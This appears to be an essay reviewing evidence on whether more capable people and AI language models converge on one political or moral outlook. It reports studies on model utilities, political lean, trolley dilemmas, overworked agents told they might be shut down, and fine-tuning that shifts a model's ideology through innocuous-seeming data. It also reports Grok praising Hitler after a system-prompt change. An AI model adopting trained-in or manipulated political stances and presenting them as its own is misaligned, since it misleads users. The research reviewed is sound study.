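A forecast that looks reasonable by itself can look worse beside competing forecasts. Four camps could each be 90% confident in a different prediction of what a superintelligence would do. The first says it would leave the economy to private owners, and the second says it would run everything by a central plan. The third expects it to turn all matter into whatever produces the most bliss, and the fourth expects it to end conscious life painlessly.

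Suppose four camps each give 90% probability to a different forecast, and at most one forecast can be right. Their probabilities add up to 360%, but the total for mutually exclusive outcomes can't exceed 100%. If the camps share the same evidence and it justifies 90% for one forecast, the other three have at most 10% between them. So at least three camps are overconfident, and all four could be, since the superintelligence might do something else entirely.

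One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If all four camps say 90% and one turns out to be right, it scores 0.01 and the others score 0.81 each, for an average of 0.61. The average would have been 0.25 if every camp had said 50%, and about 0.19 if every camp had said 25%.

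This arithmetic doesn't show which camps are wrong. A camp with an excellent argument doesn't have to lower its confidence to 25% just because three others have poor ones. But it would need an argument that the others couldn't adapt to their own views, which is also what the substitution test checks.

The disagreement gives everyone a reason to distrust the method of imagining a superintelligence and asking what it would think. If people who do this conclude 95% of the time that it would share their view, whether or not the view is true, then their conclusion is no evidence for the view.

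Forecasters can answer the suspicion that they are projecting by saying what would have led them to a different conclusion. Hayes could say that his case for Bitcoin would be weaker if nobody could freeze an AI's bank account. Witmer appeals to his own understanding, which gives critics nothing similar to check.

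## Whether more capable people agree

Researchers have asked many thousands of people of differing ability about politics. If intelligence leads minds towards one outlook, more able people should lean towards it and disagree less than other people do. A rougher test is to compare people today with their ancestors, who knew far less.

### Sumner's optimism

The economist Scott Sumner sees a pattern in which more intelligent agents have been more ethical, and he is cautiously optimistic that it will continue once AIs are smarter than humans. The blogger Peter McCluskey explains on Bayesian Investor that Sumner follows the philosopher Richard Rorty, who rejected the usual kind of moral realism, so Sumner's view is less realist than it sounds. On this view, as McCluskey understands it, moral claims can be true only in a weak sense that depends on a society and its history.

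Sumner thinks an AI that didn't adopt its makers' values would probably have better ethics than one that did. For example, if Nazis built an AI and failed to make it share their values, it would empathise with Jews more than an AI that did share them. McCluskey finds this partly right, but thinks the result probably depends on whether the Nazis' moral system contradicted itself. If it didn't, a wiser mind that started from their principles would have nothing to correct.

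In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, McCluskey divides Sumner's optimism into two claims. The first is that the world will belong to agents who cooperate and whose ethics are at least as advanced as ours. McCluskey thinks this is over 90% likely, since economic history supports it. The second is that these agents will cooperate with humans. He is much less sure of this, because he thinks people have widened their moral concern mainly when it required little sacrifice or was useful to them.

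McCluskey suggests looking at how people treat cats and chickens. Most people seem to know the ethical objections to factory farming, but their response depends more on cost than on moral insight. His impression is that greater human intelligence hasn't improved the treatment of animals, while greater wealth has improved it slightly. He offers no data for this, but people's treatment of animals is one of the few real cases in which one kind of mind is far more intelligent than another, and it is not encouraging for the less intelligent side.

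He also doubts that people can measure moral progress the way they measure economic growth. Blog of the APA (2021) points out that judging whether moral progress has happened requires a moral standard. People usually use the standards of their own time, so the past looks like a steady approach to the present even if present morality is a fad. A priest from 1650 who judged the same centuries by church attendance and obedience to parents would see a long decline.

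### Huemer's argument from history

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), Michael Huemer uses the history of moral beliefs as evidence for moral realism. He defines liberalism as a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of the individual and opposes gratuitous coercion and violence. Europe's murder rate has fallen from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3. Slavery, which Aristotle defended, is now illegal in every country. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are.

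Huemer argues that these changes need a common explanation, because they all fit one outlook, have gone in the same direction for centuries and have reached nearly every society. Biological evolution is too slow to explain them. The United States ended its segregation laws in the 1960s, for example, and genes don't change enough in a decade to account for that. Appealing to cultural change leaves unexplained why so many cultures changed in the same way. If each change had a separate cause, such as slavery not suiting industrial economies, it would be a coincidence that war, torture and the exclusion of women from voting lost support as well. Huemer thinks the simplest explanation is that liberalism is correct and people have gradually discovered this, just as astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela have come to agree about how the Earth formed.

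The complaint about present standards barely weakens this argument, because even an opponent of liberalism can agree that beliefs have moved towards it. A stronger reply is that a single cause unrelated to moral truth could have produced all the changes. In *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, Arvan (2021) reports that Nathan Cofnas proposes self-interest as part of such a cause, but disputes his explanation. Power is another candidate, as in MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of Britain pressing other countries to abolish slavery. Rich and powerful countries could have spread elections, votes for women and the abolition of slavery together, in which case it would be no coincidence that all three spread. Huemer could still ask why those countries became liberal in the first place.

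Even if Huemer is right about moral truth, his argument shows little about how intelligence affects moral views. If those views changed too fast for evolution to be the cause, then the people who supported segregation had much the same brains as their grandchildren who find it appalling. His history is better evidence for the effects of centuries of argument, schooling and growing wealth than for the effects of a more powerful brain.

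His liberalism is also too broad to help most of the forecasters. He says nearly every ethicist today is a liberal in his sense, and libertarians, democratic socialists and utilitarians could all qualify.

### Ability and political views

In a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), Steven Pinker predicts that more intelligent people will tend to be classical liberals, who value individuals' autonomy and well-being over "the constraints of tribe, authority, and tradition".

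Psychologists who test such predictions usually separate two kinds of conservatism. Social conservatives want to preserve traditional norms and a common identity. Economic conservatives favour competition and self-reliance, and are more willing to accept inequality. Jedinger and Burger (2021), in *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?*, combined 20 independent results on economic views from 46,426 people. They found a correlation of 0.07 between cognitive ability and economic conservatism, with a margin of error from 0.02 to 0.12. They also cite an earlier analysis of 67 studies that found an average correlation of −0.20 between ability and conservative attitudes, meaning that more capable people tended to be less conservative. They report that this link holds mainly for social attitudes.

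Both correlations are small. If ability and opinions each follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.07 means that someone of above-average ability has about a 52% chance of being more economically conservative than average. A correlation of −0.20 means the same person has about a 56% chance of being less socially conservative than average.

These correlations also imply very little extra agreement among people with the same test scores. On the usual statistical assumptions, their social views would still differ about 98% as much as those of the whole population, and their economic views more than 99% as much.

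The link with social views seems fairly consistent, since 57 of the 67 studies had results in the same direction. The results for economic views vary much more. Jedinger and Burger describe studies from the United States, Sweden, Denmark and Britain in which more capable people were more economically conservative, several studies that found no link, and one in which more capable people were less supportive of free markets. Those four countries are all rich democracies, so their results may not apply elsewhere.

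The best-known positive result comes from *Intelligence makes people think like economists* (2010), by Bryan Caplan and Steve Miller. They used the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey that includes a short vocabulary test, to see which members of the public share the average economist's economic beliefs. Education had seemed to be by far the best predictor, but its estimated effect fell sharply once they took intelligence into account. In a post of the same name on his blog, Bet On It, Caplan calls intelligence "the single strongest predictor of economic beliefs". Even the strongest predictor can be weak, though, and Jedinger and Burger's small average includes data from the same survey.

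Caplan and Miller think their finding supports the view that economists are right and the public is wrong. This inference is reasonable for factual questions, such as whether a tariff makes a country richer, but it doesn't extend to values. The Psychologist quotes an objection from the decision researcher Shane Frederick, who says that for someone choosing between an apple and an orange, "Einstein's preference for apples seems irrelevant". Caplan and Miller agree with him.

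More capable people are slightly less attached to tradition and slightly more supportive of markets. This combination resembles a weak form of libertarianism, so a libertarian might still find these results encouraging. But a recent Swedish study gives a different explanation for the greater support for markets.

*Class background influences whether genetic predisposition for intelligence drives you left, or right* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study by the political scientist Rafael Ahlskog of fraternal twins born between 1943 and 1958. Fraternal twins grow up in the same family but inherit different genes by chance, so comparing them can show the effects of genetic differences. Ahlskog gave each twin a score summarising the genetic variants associated with cognitive performance, then compared the scores with the twins' answers to 12 questions about taxes, welfare and regulation.

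On average, a higher score had practically no effect on economic views. But it led to more left-wing views among twins from poorer families and more right-wing views among twins from richer ones. Ahlskog suggests that cognitive ability helps people work out which policies serve the class they grew up in. The pattern held after he accounted for the twins' own adult income and education. Twins with higher scores also tended to be less socially conservative, whatever their family's class.

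If Ahlskog is right, greater ability can make people's economic views diverge. But the twins grew up in a country where class dominated politics, and the genetic score captures only part of what makes people differ in ability. Jedinger and Burger found a different pair of opposing effects in a survey of 3,375 Americans. More capable people earned more, which was associated with economic conservatism, but they also had less need for certainty, which was associated with economic views further to the left.

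### Kahan's experiment

A capable person might also use their ability to defend what they already believe. Kahan, Peters and colleagues tested this with 1,111 American adults in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (2017). They measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and a habit of checking first impressions. Then they gave everyone a table of results from an invented study.

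Some people saw results for a skin cream in a problem like this one. Of the patients who used the cream, 200 got better and 80 got worse. Of those who didn't, 100 got better and 20 got worse. The cream did harm, because only 71% of its users got better, compared with 83% of the other patients. Someone who compares only 200 with 80, or 200 with 100, could wrongly conclude that it works.

Others saw the same kind of table with different labels, showing whether crime rose or fell in cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and in cities that hadn't. The researchers also switched the column headings for some people, so the correct answer sometimes favoured the ban and sometimes counted against it.

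Among the most numerate tenth of participants, 75% answered correctly about the cream, but only 57% did about guns. People whose politics fitted the right answer were more likely to give it than people whose politics fitted the wrong one. The gap was 25 percentage points among less numerate people and 45 points among highly numerate people. Numerate people seemed to do the harder calculation mainly when they disliked the easy answer.

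Kahan and his colleagues think this can make sense for an individual. One voter's mistaken belief about gun laws changes nothing, but a person who disagrees with friends about guns can lose those friends. They add that few factual questions become tests of loyalty. Americans don't divide politically over whether antibiotics work, for example, or whether a common currency backed by the government is better than barter.

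Later studies mostly failed to find the same effect. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) lists one independent team in Australia that replicated it, six studies that didn't, and three with mixed results. One of the six, *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues), tested 746 people and found that the more numerate were no more divided. Kahan objected to an early failed replication in an email printed on Andrew Gelman's blog (2018), because that study had a different number of participants and spread of numeracy and political views.

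Stagnaro and his colleagues designed their own study to meet this kind of objection. They tested 2,355 people from a panel that represents the American population, after one of the original researchers agreed that the panel was suitable. The problems covered guns, health care, immigration, policing and taxes. People were about nine percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the right answer suited their politics. But numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer suited them or not. On gun control, the topic of the original study, the political gap looked smaller among more numerate people, though this could have been due to chance.

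Newer evidence supports the convergence claim better than Kahan's result did, at least on questions of fact. More able people on both sides got closer to the right answer. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook similarly found that better reasoners were generally more likely to hold pro-science beliefs on controversial topics, and found very little sign that they were reasoning to suit their politics. But in Stagnaro's study, ability didn't remove political bias. It improved accuracy equally for people who liked the answer and people who didn't, so the gap between them didn't change.

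### What experts agree on

Tests of numeracy take minutes, while professional philosophers spend years on moral questions. Bourget and Chalmers, in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, asked 1,785 English-speaking philosophers for their views. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* give the share who accept or lean towards each answer:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are there moral truths? | Moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
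| Which approach to ethics is right? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
| Which political philosophy is right? | Egalitarianism 44%, communitarianism 27%, libertarianism 13% |
| Would you enter the experience machine? | No 77%, yes 13% |

Consequentialists judge acts by their results, and utilitarianism is the best-known version. Deontologists believe in duties that hold even when breaking them would do more good, such as a duty not to kill one person to save five. Virtue ethicists ask what a person of good character would do. Philosophers could choose more than one approach. When PhilPapers counts only those who chose a single one, the figures fall to 25% for virtue ethics, 21% for consequentialism and 20% for deontology.

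Most philosophers are moral realists, but they disagree about what the moral truth is. A utilitarian can't reasonably say that people who think hard about ethics end up as utilitarians, since more than two-thirds of these philosophers don't even lean towards consequentialism, the broader view that includes utilitarianism.

The experience machine is an imaginary device that would give someone a lifetime of pleasant illusions. If pleasant experience were all that made a life good, it would be hard to see what was wrong with living in the machine. Someone could still refuse to enter for other people's sake, so the 77% who would stay out aren't all rejecting classical utilitarianism.

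Philosophers agree more about some practical questions. About 82% think abortion in the first three months is permissible, and 75% think capital punishment is not. Careful thought may have led philosophers with different theories to the same answers. The agreement could also reflect what English-speaking academics tend to believe anyway, and a survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

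Economists, by contrast, agree about much of their subject. Caplan and Miller could use the average economist as a benchmark only because of this agreement. Nearly all economists accept, for instance, that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything, and that the total wealth in an economy is not fixed. These are claims about how economies work, and someone can accept both and want high taxes, low taxes or public ownership.

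### From people to machines

Even the small links between ability and political views may overstate the effect of ability. Able people tend to stay in education longer, and *Educational attainment has a causal effect on economic, but not social ideology* (Hebbelstrup, Weinschenk and colleagues) compared Danish twins and found that schooling itself changes economic views. *Quantifying Bias from Measurable and Unmeasurable Confounders* (Ahlskog and Oskarsson, 2022) compared identical twins, who share their genes and upbringing, on 34 policy questions. It examined about ten possible influences on political views, including income, trust and IQ, and concluded that about half of a typical estimated effect comes from genes and family background, even when the estimate already allows for income, education and occupation.

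The range of human ability is also narrow compared with the gap between a person and a superintelligence. If the average correlations of 0.07 and −0.20 still held for a machine 50 standard deviations above the human average, we would expect it to be 3.5 standard deviations more economically conservative than the average person and 10 standard deviations less socially conservative. On a typical five-point survey question, the most extreme answer is only about two standard deviations from the average, so no answer could express such views.

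People of every level of ability also share a biology. Experienced cooks may all agree that a soup needs salt, but this is partly because they have similar tongues. Likewise, thoughtful people may agree that cruelty is wrong partly because nearly all of them have some sympathy for others, which a machine might lack.

The differences between machines and people could also make machines agree more than people do. If Kahan is right that people defend their side's beliefs to avoid losing friends, a machine without friends would have less reason to do so, unless its developers had rewarded it for pleasing one side.

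Ahlskog's result is even harder to apply to a machine. Ability seems to have helped the Swedish twins recognize their class interest, and the direction in which it shifted their views depended on their parents' income and education. A superintelligence would have no parents or childhood class. It might have its own interests or serve its owner's, and a forecaster would need to know which before using the twins to predict its views on tax.

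## Whether more capable AI models converge on one outlook

Researchers can test for convergence more directly in language models than in people, because they can ask the same questions of models with very different abilities. To support a convergence claim, an opinion should grow stronger as models become more capable, whichever company builds them. It should also persist when researchers ask about it in different ways, and appear without training that instills it, whether deliberately or through the choice of data. The models' apparent preference for Bitcoin did badly on this test, since it differed greatly between developers and nearly reversed when the question gave the money a different purpose.

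### How a model can come to seem convinced

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of human writing, a stage called pre-training that produces a base model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) measured the politics of the text used to train open-source models. Every dataset leaned left, and the models' political stances correlated strongly with those in the data. Most base models already showed this correlation, and it lasted through post-training.

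Post-training can also create opinions. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares seven base models with the chat models that labs in the United States, France and China made from them, and concludes that geopolitical bias enters in post-training. The two findings concern different subjects, so both could be right. A model might get its view of taxes from its pretraining data and its view of China from the people who post-trained it.

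Developers and users can also change a model's answers without further training. For example, a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, can tell it to play a part. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), a right-wing authoritarian persona moved every tested model in that direction. A left-libertarian persona moved all the models with at least 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) into the left-libertarian quarter of the test, but had mixed effects on smaller ones. In these tests, "left" refers to economics and "libertarian" to personal freedom, so a left-libertarian may want high taxes.

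Larger models' ability to play many roles makes it hard to know whether their usual answers express a conviction or another role. It doesn't prove that larger models have weaker convictions, because a model could have a conviction and still play roles that contradict it.

### Fitting utilities to forced choices

The best-known evidence for convergence comes from Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*. They had 23 models choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They estimated the probability of each choice by repeating the questions and swapping the order of the options.

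They then looked for a set of numbers that would explain all of a model's choices. Each outcome *x* gets an average utility *μ<sub>x</sub>*, for how much the model wants it, and a variance *σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup>, for how much that varies between answers. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is then:

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ<sub>x</sub>* − *μ<sub>y</sub>*) / √(*σ<sub>x</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *σ<sub>y</sub>*<sup>2</sup>))

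Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If the poverty outcome has an average utility of 1 and the kayak 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose less poverty 84% of the time. A model's preferences are coherent if one set of such numbers predicts its choices well.

More capable models had more coherent preferences. Weak models sometimes expressed circular preferences, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. The largest models did so less than 1% of the time. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, they named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

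Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies had made them. This is the finding most relevant to a convergence claim. They also asked the models about 150 American policy proposals. Most models gave similar answers, which fits earlier reports that models lean left.

The similarity grows with capability and extends across developers, but training may still explain it. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that it comes from overlapping pre-training data. If so, models would agree more as they learned that data better, and they would also agree on its mistakes.

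Two other factors could exaggerate the convergence. Weaker models answer more erratically, which can make them seem to disagree even when their preferences match. The list also includes many outcomes that hardly anyone disputes, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth, and models that agree this is bad may still disagree about policies such as rent control.

### Shared tastes that nobody trained

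In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers choose between tasks and then start the one they chose, because merely choosing between two descriptions has no consequences for a model. More capable models again had stronger preferences and fewer circular ones. On professional tasks, however, the drop in circular preferences was unclear once models that strongly favoured either the first or the second option listed were excluded.

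The models also had similar preferences. They preferred explaining concepts to giving ethical judgements, and technical tasks to real estate tasks. The rankings of a typical pair of models had a correlation of 0.79 for types of question and about 0.5 to 0.6 for professional tasks. When the models could write about anything, 84% of their essays were "contemplative", and memory and attention were the most common subjects.

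Wang and colleagues argue that developers' training aims don't explain many of these preferences. For example, companies want models that will do dull work, yet the more capable models avoided it more. This is some of the best evidence that models from different companies can come to share preferences nobody intended. But the researchers had no access to the base models, so they couldn't tell whether the preferences came from pre-training. A dislike of alphabetising could easily come from human writing, and it is very different from a view about who should own factories.

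The agreement can be even closer on questions about values. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, put 3,000 everyday dilemmas to ten leading models. The values behind the models' choices correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, while the 47 people in the study varied widely. However, the models' self-reported values correlated at only 0.32 with the values they acted on, compared with 0.41 for people.

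*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) similarly reports that each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-5 expressed a narrower range of values than the one before. It also finds that training a base model to follow instructions both narrows its values and shifts them, in directions that differ between models. A model with more consistent values may therefore be expressing whatever values its developer trained into it.

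### When the question changes

The most widely quoted result in *Utility Engineering* is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated this exchange rate from many separate choices, and the model's answer to a direct question may contradict it.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same set of countries on two scales. On a four-point scale with no neutral option, the model favoured some countries over others. When the scale had a midpoint for "no preference", the model chose it for every pair of countries. The result therefore depends on whether the scale includes a neutral option. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally, because its training may have taught it that "no preference" is the proper answer.

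Online critics raised a related problem with the original question, which asks the model which "state of the world" it would prefer. A model could interpret this as asking which news would be more welcome, not whose life it would save.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's task affects its values. Five models compared 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall rankings hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. For example, the models nearly always put saving a life above receiving money, and receiving money above going into debt.

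The details changed a lot from task to task. On average, 61% of outcomes ranked significantly differently between at least two tasks. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was about 2.5 times the lowest. For six of seven world regions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there when it was writing a school essay, but it did so for none of them when writing a news article.

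Claude was the most capable of the five models and the most sensitive to the task, while the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least sensitive. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but this is the opposite of what we would expect if greater capability gave a model one settled outlook.

It is also unclear whether these preferences guide behaviour. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven recent models and predicted 94% of the choices they had set aside for testing. But Wang and colleagues report that offering models their preferred outcomes had no reliable effect on how well they worked, so the preferences may be weak.

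### Which way the models lean

Most measurements find that language models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had eight models role-play through 20 scenarios and scored them on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The exception was Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, which averaged about −8, but its answers varied so much that this wasn't significantly different from zero.

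*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compares models' positions with votes in parliaments and finds that the models are left-leaning or centrist, with a bias against right-wing conservative parties.

Some evidence suggests that larger models lean further left. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, gave open models the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, an online tool that helps Germans find the party closest to their views. For each model, they calculated the political lean of an imaginary parliament in which each party's seats depended on how far the model agreed with it. A parliament made up entirely of the left-wing party Die Linke would score 100% to the left. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored 9% to the left on average, those with 32 billion scored 14%, and the largest scored 22%. The real parliament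 elected in 2025 scored 37% to the right.

Larger models appear to lean further left, but this may be partly because they understand the test statements better. A small model that ignored the statements and answered at random would agree about equally with every party and score close to zero, which would make it look moderate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) takes this problem into account and finds a left-libertarian tendency among larger models that respond reliably to the content of the statements, but warns that this doesn't prove that every model has a stable ideology.

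A model's political lean also depends on the language it is prompted in. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), models were most left-libertarian in English, and some were centrist or right-leaning in Turkish, Slovenian or Romanian. Switching to Turkish doesn't make a model less intelligent, but the model may have learned from less Turkish text, written by people with different politics.

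*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asks nine models about 24 political issues, and all nine took the same side on eight of them. When the researchers varied the prompt, the models kept their positions in 118 of 216 model-issue pairs, and changing the language had the largest effect. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, consistently supported the Chinese government, while most of the others opposed it. The same arguments about China were available to all the models, so the disagreement probably comes from where and how companies trained them.

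AI models generally lean left, but more intelligent people tend to be slightly further right on economics, so the human evidence conflicts with a socialist's claim that the models' lean is a sign of what intelligence favours. A socialist could instead cite *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), which argues that the lean is inevitable in models that developers have aligned with human values. If that is right, the lean comes from what developers want models to be like, and a more intelligent model with other aims might not share it.

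### Whether reasoning makes models utilitarian

In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push a person off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians generally accept both sacrifices, while many other people accept only the first.

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported in 2025 that o1-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers, gave more utilitarian responses than GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first. They asked whether smarter models might be more open to utilitarian calculation. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four OpenAI models and several wordings.

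GPT-4o answered yes only 14% of the time to the original wording, "Should I pull the lever?", and mostly refused or gave no clear answer. It answered yes every time when the question described the situation in full, and 99% of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever is "morally permissible". The reasoning models answered yes at least 86% of the time under every wording. Reasoning seems to have made the answers more consistent but to have had little effect on which answer the models favoured.

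The footbridge results are more encouraging for the utilitarian. When the question described the situation, the reasoning model o3-mini endorsed pushing the person in 71% of its responses and o3 in 43%, while GPT-4o never did. But GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason before answering, endorsed pushing 92% of the time when asked whether it was permissible. Himmelreich also found that GPT-4o's share of "yes" answers to the original trolley question fell from 30% to 14% in nine days, though the model and wording were the same.

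These were older models, but newer ones also accept sacrificing one person to save more in easy cases. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five leading models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, all said that diverting the trolley was permissible and called their reasoning utilitarian. Many people who aren't utilitarians would divert it too, so this case can't show whether the models would accept utilitarianism's less popular conclusions.

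*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) tests 75 versions of models on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. Larger models made choices closer to people's, which is a kind of convergence on what humans already think. If intelligence led to a moral truth that most people have missed, we would expect the most capable models to move away from popular opinion at some point.

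### Overworked agents

A model's politics can also change while it works. In *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, Imas, Nguyen and Hall (2026) ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each model that it was "Worker C" in a team of four and had to summarise a technical document. The manager quickly accepted the work with clear feedback in half of the sessions, and in the rest rejected adequate work five or six times without explaining what was wrong. The researchers also varied the pay, how polite the manager was, and whether poor performers might be "shut down and replaced".

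Afterwards, the models rated political statements from 1 to 7. Those that had done the grinding work rated the system as less legitimate and agreed more that society needs radical restructuring. The average shifts were small, about 0.1 to 0.3 points. The largest effect was in Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose ratings of the system's legitimacy were 0.6 standard deviations lower after grinding work than after light work. If its ratings followed a bell curve, about 73% of those given after light work would be higher than the average rating after grinding work.

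Unlike the other two models, Sonnet also became more supportive of redistribution and labour unions. Pay and the manager's tone made little difference. In a smaller follow-up, models wrote notes for future versions of themselves. Notes from grinding sessions made those later versions more critical of the system, even when the later versions had light work.

Imas, Nguyen and Hall suggest that the models were role-playing the kind of person who does such work in their training texts. They don't claim that the models had sincerely become Marxists. Some of the models' writing also showed that they knew they were in an experiment. Even if the workers in those texts were right about their employers, as a socialist could argue, the models had learned nothing new about economics between the first draft and the sixth, so greater insight is unlikely to explain the change.

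### Changing a model's politics by training

Fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) has larger effects. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, wrote 200 questions about economics, with right-leaning and left-leaning answers to each. All the answers were factually defensible and written in dry academic prose. The researchers trained one copy of GPT-4.1 on the right-leaning answers and another on the left-leaning ones.

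The copies moved in opposite directions on subjects that the training never mentioned, including criminal justice, the environment and cultural taste. Training a model to recommend country music also made its answers more extreme on questions that invited hard-right views. Its average extremity score was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.09 for the original model.

Some of the change was a general loss of restraint. The copy trained on right-leaning economics also became more extreme on questions that invited hard-left views, where it scored 0.31, close to the left-leaning copy's 0.37. *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) finds that fine-tuning can change a model's score on political tests whatever the training data is about. But a general loss of restraint can't explain why training on left-leaning and right-leaning answers moved GPT-4.1 in opposite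 directions on so many subjects.

The fine-tuned models' accuracy on a test of school mathematics stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. So at GPT-4.1's level of ability, a few hundred examples can produce either outlook without making the model noticeably less capable. This supports the modest version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that different goals are possible at the same level of intelligence, although the opinions a model expresses in a chat are not the same as final goals.

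Training can make a model more moderate. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of American citizens, using profiles based on census data, and trained Llama 3.1 8B to share its preferences. The model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73% to 91% on choices it hadn't seen in training, and its political bias visibly shrank.

### What developers choose

Elon Musk says he wants Grok to seek the truth, even when it is politically incorrect. xAI has nevertheless adjusted Grok's politics through its instructions. In May 2025 the company said an unauthorised change to the system prompt had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In July xAI added a line telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well supported, then removed it after Grok praised Hitler in posts on X.

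Musk could defend such changes to Grok as corrections, since a model trained mostly on left-leaning text may need a push to report the facts fairly. That aim is reasonable, but xAI still has to decide which answers are biased and how hard to push, so Grok's politics partly reflect the company's judgement about what is true.

Other developers make different choices. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution that it uses to train its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to give balanced information on political questions and, by default, to keep its own opinions on contested issues to itself, as most professionals do with the public. It also asks Claude to put safety, including human oversight, ahead of its other values, because training may have given Claude mistaken values without anyone noticing. Anthropic is therefore not relying on intelligence alone to make Claude good.

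Anthropic and OpenAI also test their models for political bias. OpenAI's evaluation, published in 2025, penalizes a model for presenting a political opinion as its own. As with the standard of equal approval, a good score reveals little about what the model would conclude by its own reasoning.

### Whether training hides a model's real view

Someone who expects convergence can reply that this evidence doesn't show where free reasoning leads if companies train models to be neutral or to please users. A superintelligence that could examine its own training and discard what it found unjustified might reach the outlook that training now hides. The shared tastes that Wang and colleagues found give this reply some support, because they suggest that models can develop preferences their developers never asked for.

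One way to look for views that post-training may hide is to study models before that stage. Ceron and colleagues found that most of these base models' stances already matched the politics of their training data. A base model is still imitating the people who wrote that data, so its stances are not the result of its own free inquiry.

The reply also fails the substitution test. A libertarian can say that left-leaning data hides the models' underlying tendency to favor property rights, and a socialist can say that corporate caution hides their underlying tendency to favor workers. Neither can cite current models' output as evidence, because both have argued that training distorts it.

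A better test would start with models trained on very different writings, some mostly by socialists and some mostly by libertarians. Researchers would make the models increasingly capable, give them the same new evidence and time to reflect, and see whether their opinions converged. Agreement about whether equality matters more than liberty would be real evidence for the convergence claim, since it would be more surprising than agreement about economic facts. None of the studies described here ran such a test. Graham and colleagues showed that training can make copies of one model diverge, but did not show whether the copies would converge again if they could reconsider.

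Even that experiment would cover only models that researchers can build, and convergence might begin at higher levels of ability. Anyone who makes this reply should therefore say in advance how capable a system must be before it expresses its own view despite its training. Otherwise, they can explain away every new model that disagrees with them by saying that training has masked its view.
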